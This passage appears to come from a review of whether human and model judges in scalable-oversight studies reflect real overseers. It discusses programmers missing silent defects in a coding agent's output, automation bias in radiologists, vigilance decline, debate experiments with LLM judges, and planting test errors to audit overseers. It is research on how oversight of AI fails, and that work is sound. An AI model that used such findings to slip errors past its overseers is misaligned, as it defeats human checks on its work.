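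Including a few slow readers in the sample may not solve the problem either, because those with a perfect approval rating on Prolific have learned to cope with long online tasks, and an insurance clerk who reads at the same speed may not have.

Volunteers and working overseers would still work under different conditions even if their traits matched perfectly. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people were much harder to mislead when they learned whether their earlier answers were right. If only the volunteers get this feedback, adjusting for traits will not correct the result.

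### Programmers who missed hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to real oversight. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions. For two others, it had an obvious defect that caused an automatic check to fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. For the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the check did not catch.

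In one task, for example, the function was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who tested it with a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so an employer couldn't use their confidence to decide which code to review again.

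Most of the failures happened despite extra checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. They fixed it in 26 of those, failed to recognise it in five, and recognised it but couldn't fix it in four. They also fixed two defects that they found in other ways. The AI Act's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias therefore seems a weak safeguard by itself, because these participants knew that the check was incomplete and most still didn't find the test that would have exposed the defect.

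Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on the fix rate. Reweighting these figures for a company where 70% of reviewers are advanced and 30% intermediate gives an expected rate of about 52%. But only seven participants were advanced, so the true rate for advanced programmers could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to over 80%.

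Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They had seen their results in between, so feedback may have helped, but they had also had more practice. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap.

A visible failure may also have put people on guard, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people. If the warning had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before the obvious one, but it fell to 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people too relaxed, but with six people the difference could easily be chance.

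The most useful signs of careful checking came from comparing each participant's own results across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they fixed the defect. Participants who gave themselves high ratings in general didn't necessarily check more than those who gave themselves low ones. Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes), though some of that extra time must have gone into the repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate careful checking.

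The study can't show whether attention or thinking style matters, because the researchers report no measure of either. Participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze, so the researchers excluded anyone who needed prescription glasses to work at a laptop. The participants were aged 19 to 35, and some saw little reason to make an effort. One said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." But two-thirds of the agent's solutions contained a defect, which should have made these participants more suspicious than a programmer whose agent is usually right.

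### Experienced radiologists

Python skill predicted who found the defects, but experience predicts performance less reliably in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and co-authors (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

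A larger study found no such advantage. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) examined how AI help changed the performance of 140 radiologists on chest X-rays. The effect varied from person to person, but years of experience, specialism and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict it. Radiologists who performed worse without AI didn't consistently gain more from it either.

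The two studies used different images and measured different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But in the larger one, AI helped some radiologists more than others, and the usual records didn't capture the reason. Attention, thinking style and differences in how people use the tool are all plausible explanations. This is a reason for caution about reweighting by job title or years of service just because those are in the personnel file.

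### Watching for rare errors

Psychologists began to study long, uneventful monitoring during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals. Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed clearly more of the jumps after the first half hour. Few debate experiments keep judges at work long enough for such a decline to matter, but an overseer's shift may last eight hours.

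People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. If the same applies to reading, judges in a study where half the answers are wrong will seem much better at catching errors than they would be at work, where errors are rarer.

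People also differ in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 people short tests of visual memory, vigilance and control of attention. Together with introversion and accuracy on common targets, the scores accounted for more than half of the variation in how well people found rare ones. Accuracy on common targets is itself a measure of search skill, so the attention tests explain only part of that variation. Still, the result suggests that individual differences that hardly matter in a 20-minute debate could matter a good deal in an overseer's work.

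Laboratory evidence suggests that shorter spells of checking would suit people with ADHD. In *Sustained attention in adult ADHD*, Tucha and co-authors (2017) compared 29 adults with ADHD and 30 without on four 20-minute attention tests. On several of them, the ADHD group's performance declined more as the test went on.

Autistic people may have an advantage in some monitoring jobs. In *Practice Makes Improvement*, Gonzalez and co-authors (2013) gave autistic and non-autistic adults a simulated luggage-screening task. Both groups were equally good at spotting the target items, but the autistic adults improved faster at correctly clearing bags that contained none. Most cases a working overseer reviews contain no error, so clearing them correctly is a large part of the job.

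None of these tasks involved reading an AI system's output, and the participants didn't choose the work. A programmer with ADHD may have picked a job with variety and learned when to take breaks or use medication, and so may do better than the laboratory results suggest. A dyslexic overseer might have no trouble reading a scan but struggle with a six-page explanation of it. Employers can also adapt the job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue, which would probably help most people and might help those with ADHD more.

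An employer could avoid much of the guesswork by testing its own overseers. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A company could similarly plant known errors in an AI system's output, then compare how many its overseers catch early and late in a shift, or with different layouts. It would have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it, and keep the errors fairly rare, because frequent ones would make overseers more alert than usual.

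### Language models in place of human judges

Recruiting radiologists or programmers is expensive, so researchers often use language models as judges instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early test. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a strong model, as the debater or consultant, and mostly weaker models as the judge. The test covered nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic, and took about five million model calls, far more responses than researchers could afford to collect from people.

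Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, but otherwise made little or no difference. In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and the judge was as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a correct one. With debate, judges were better at spotting when the AI had chosen the wrong answer.

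Kenton and colleagues described their judges as stand-ins for people and called for comparison studies with human judges. They suspected that the models did poorly partly because they had been trained to answer questions directly and were unfamiliar with judging debates. People wouldn't have this problem. The later comparison by Carro and colleagues supports this caution, since debate helped people correct their judgements but didn't help weaker AI models do so.

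Even a model that matched the average person would be a poor guide to how judgments vary between people. Weatherhead and colleagues had models play people with set levels of cognitive reflection and need for cognition. Claude Sonnet 5's simulated people had almost the same average score on the older reflection test as the real people, but only 20% of them got two or three of the four problems right, compared with 73% of the real people. Half of the simulated people got all four right, and most of the rest got one or none.

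The simulated people's mistakes were also too consistent. Among real people, scores on the older and newer reflection tests correlated at 0.36, so someone who fell for the tricks in one often did well on the other. In the three simulations where scores varied at all, they correlated at 0.88 to 0.97. A model told to play an unreflective person seems to fall for tricks in general, whereas a real person falls for only some. A panel of such simulated judges would probably share far more errors than a panel of people, and so make voting look less useful than it is.

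The models did reproduce need for cognition well, but that was an easier test, because a model given a description of someone who enjoys complex problems only has to repeat this on a questionnaire. The match was worse when the researchers asked for decisions. In one scenario, a person taking a medication sees a worrying claim about it on social media. Simulated answers mentioned consulting regulators and official guidance far more often than real people's answers did. The researchers counted fifteen behaviours across this scenario and one about a restaurant booking, and every simulation exaggerated at least eight of them by 20 percentage points or more.

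The results also depended on settings unrelated to the person being simulated. Turning off Claude Sonnet 5's extended reasoning removed most of its tempting wrong answers, whereas a person who thinks less would be expected to give more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol gave only one such answer in 2,400 attempts across all the levels of reflection it was told to show.

The simulated people didn't judge debates, so applying these results to oversight is an inference. But the results are a strong reason not to use simulated people to fill a gap in a reweighting calculation. If an experiment included no slow readers, a researcher could tell a model to judge the debates as a slow reader and multiply the result by slow readers' share of the workforce. The total would then appear to cover the whole workforce, even though no slow reader had judged a debate. Models are more useful for trying out many designs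 cheaply, so researchers can spend their budget for human judges on the most promising ones.
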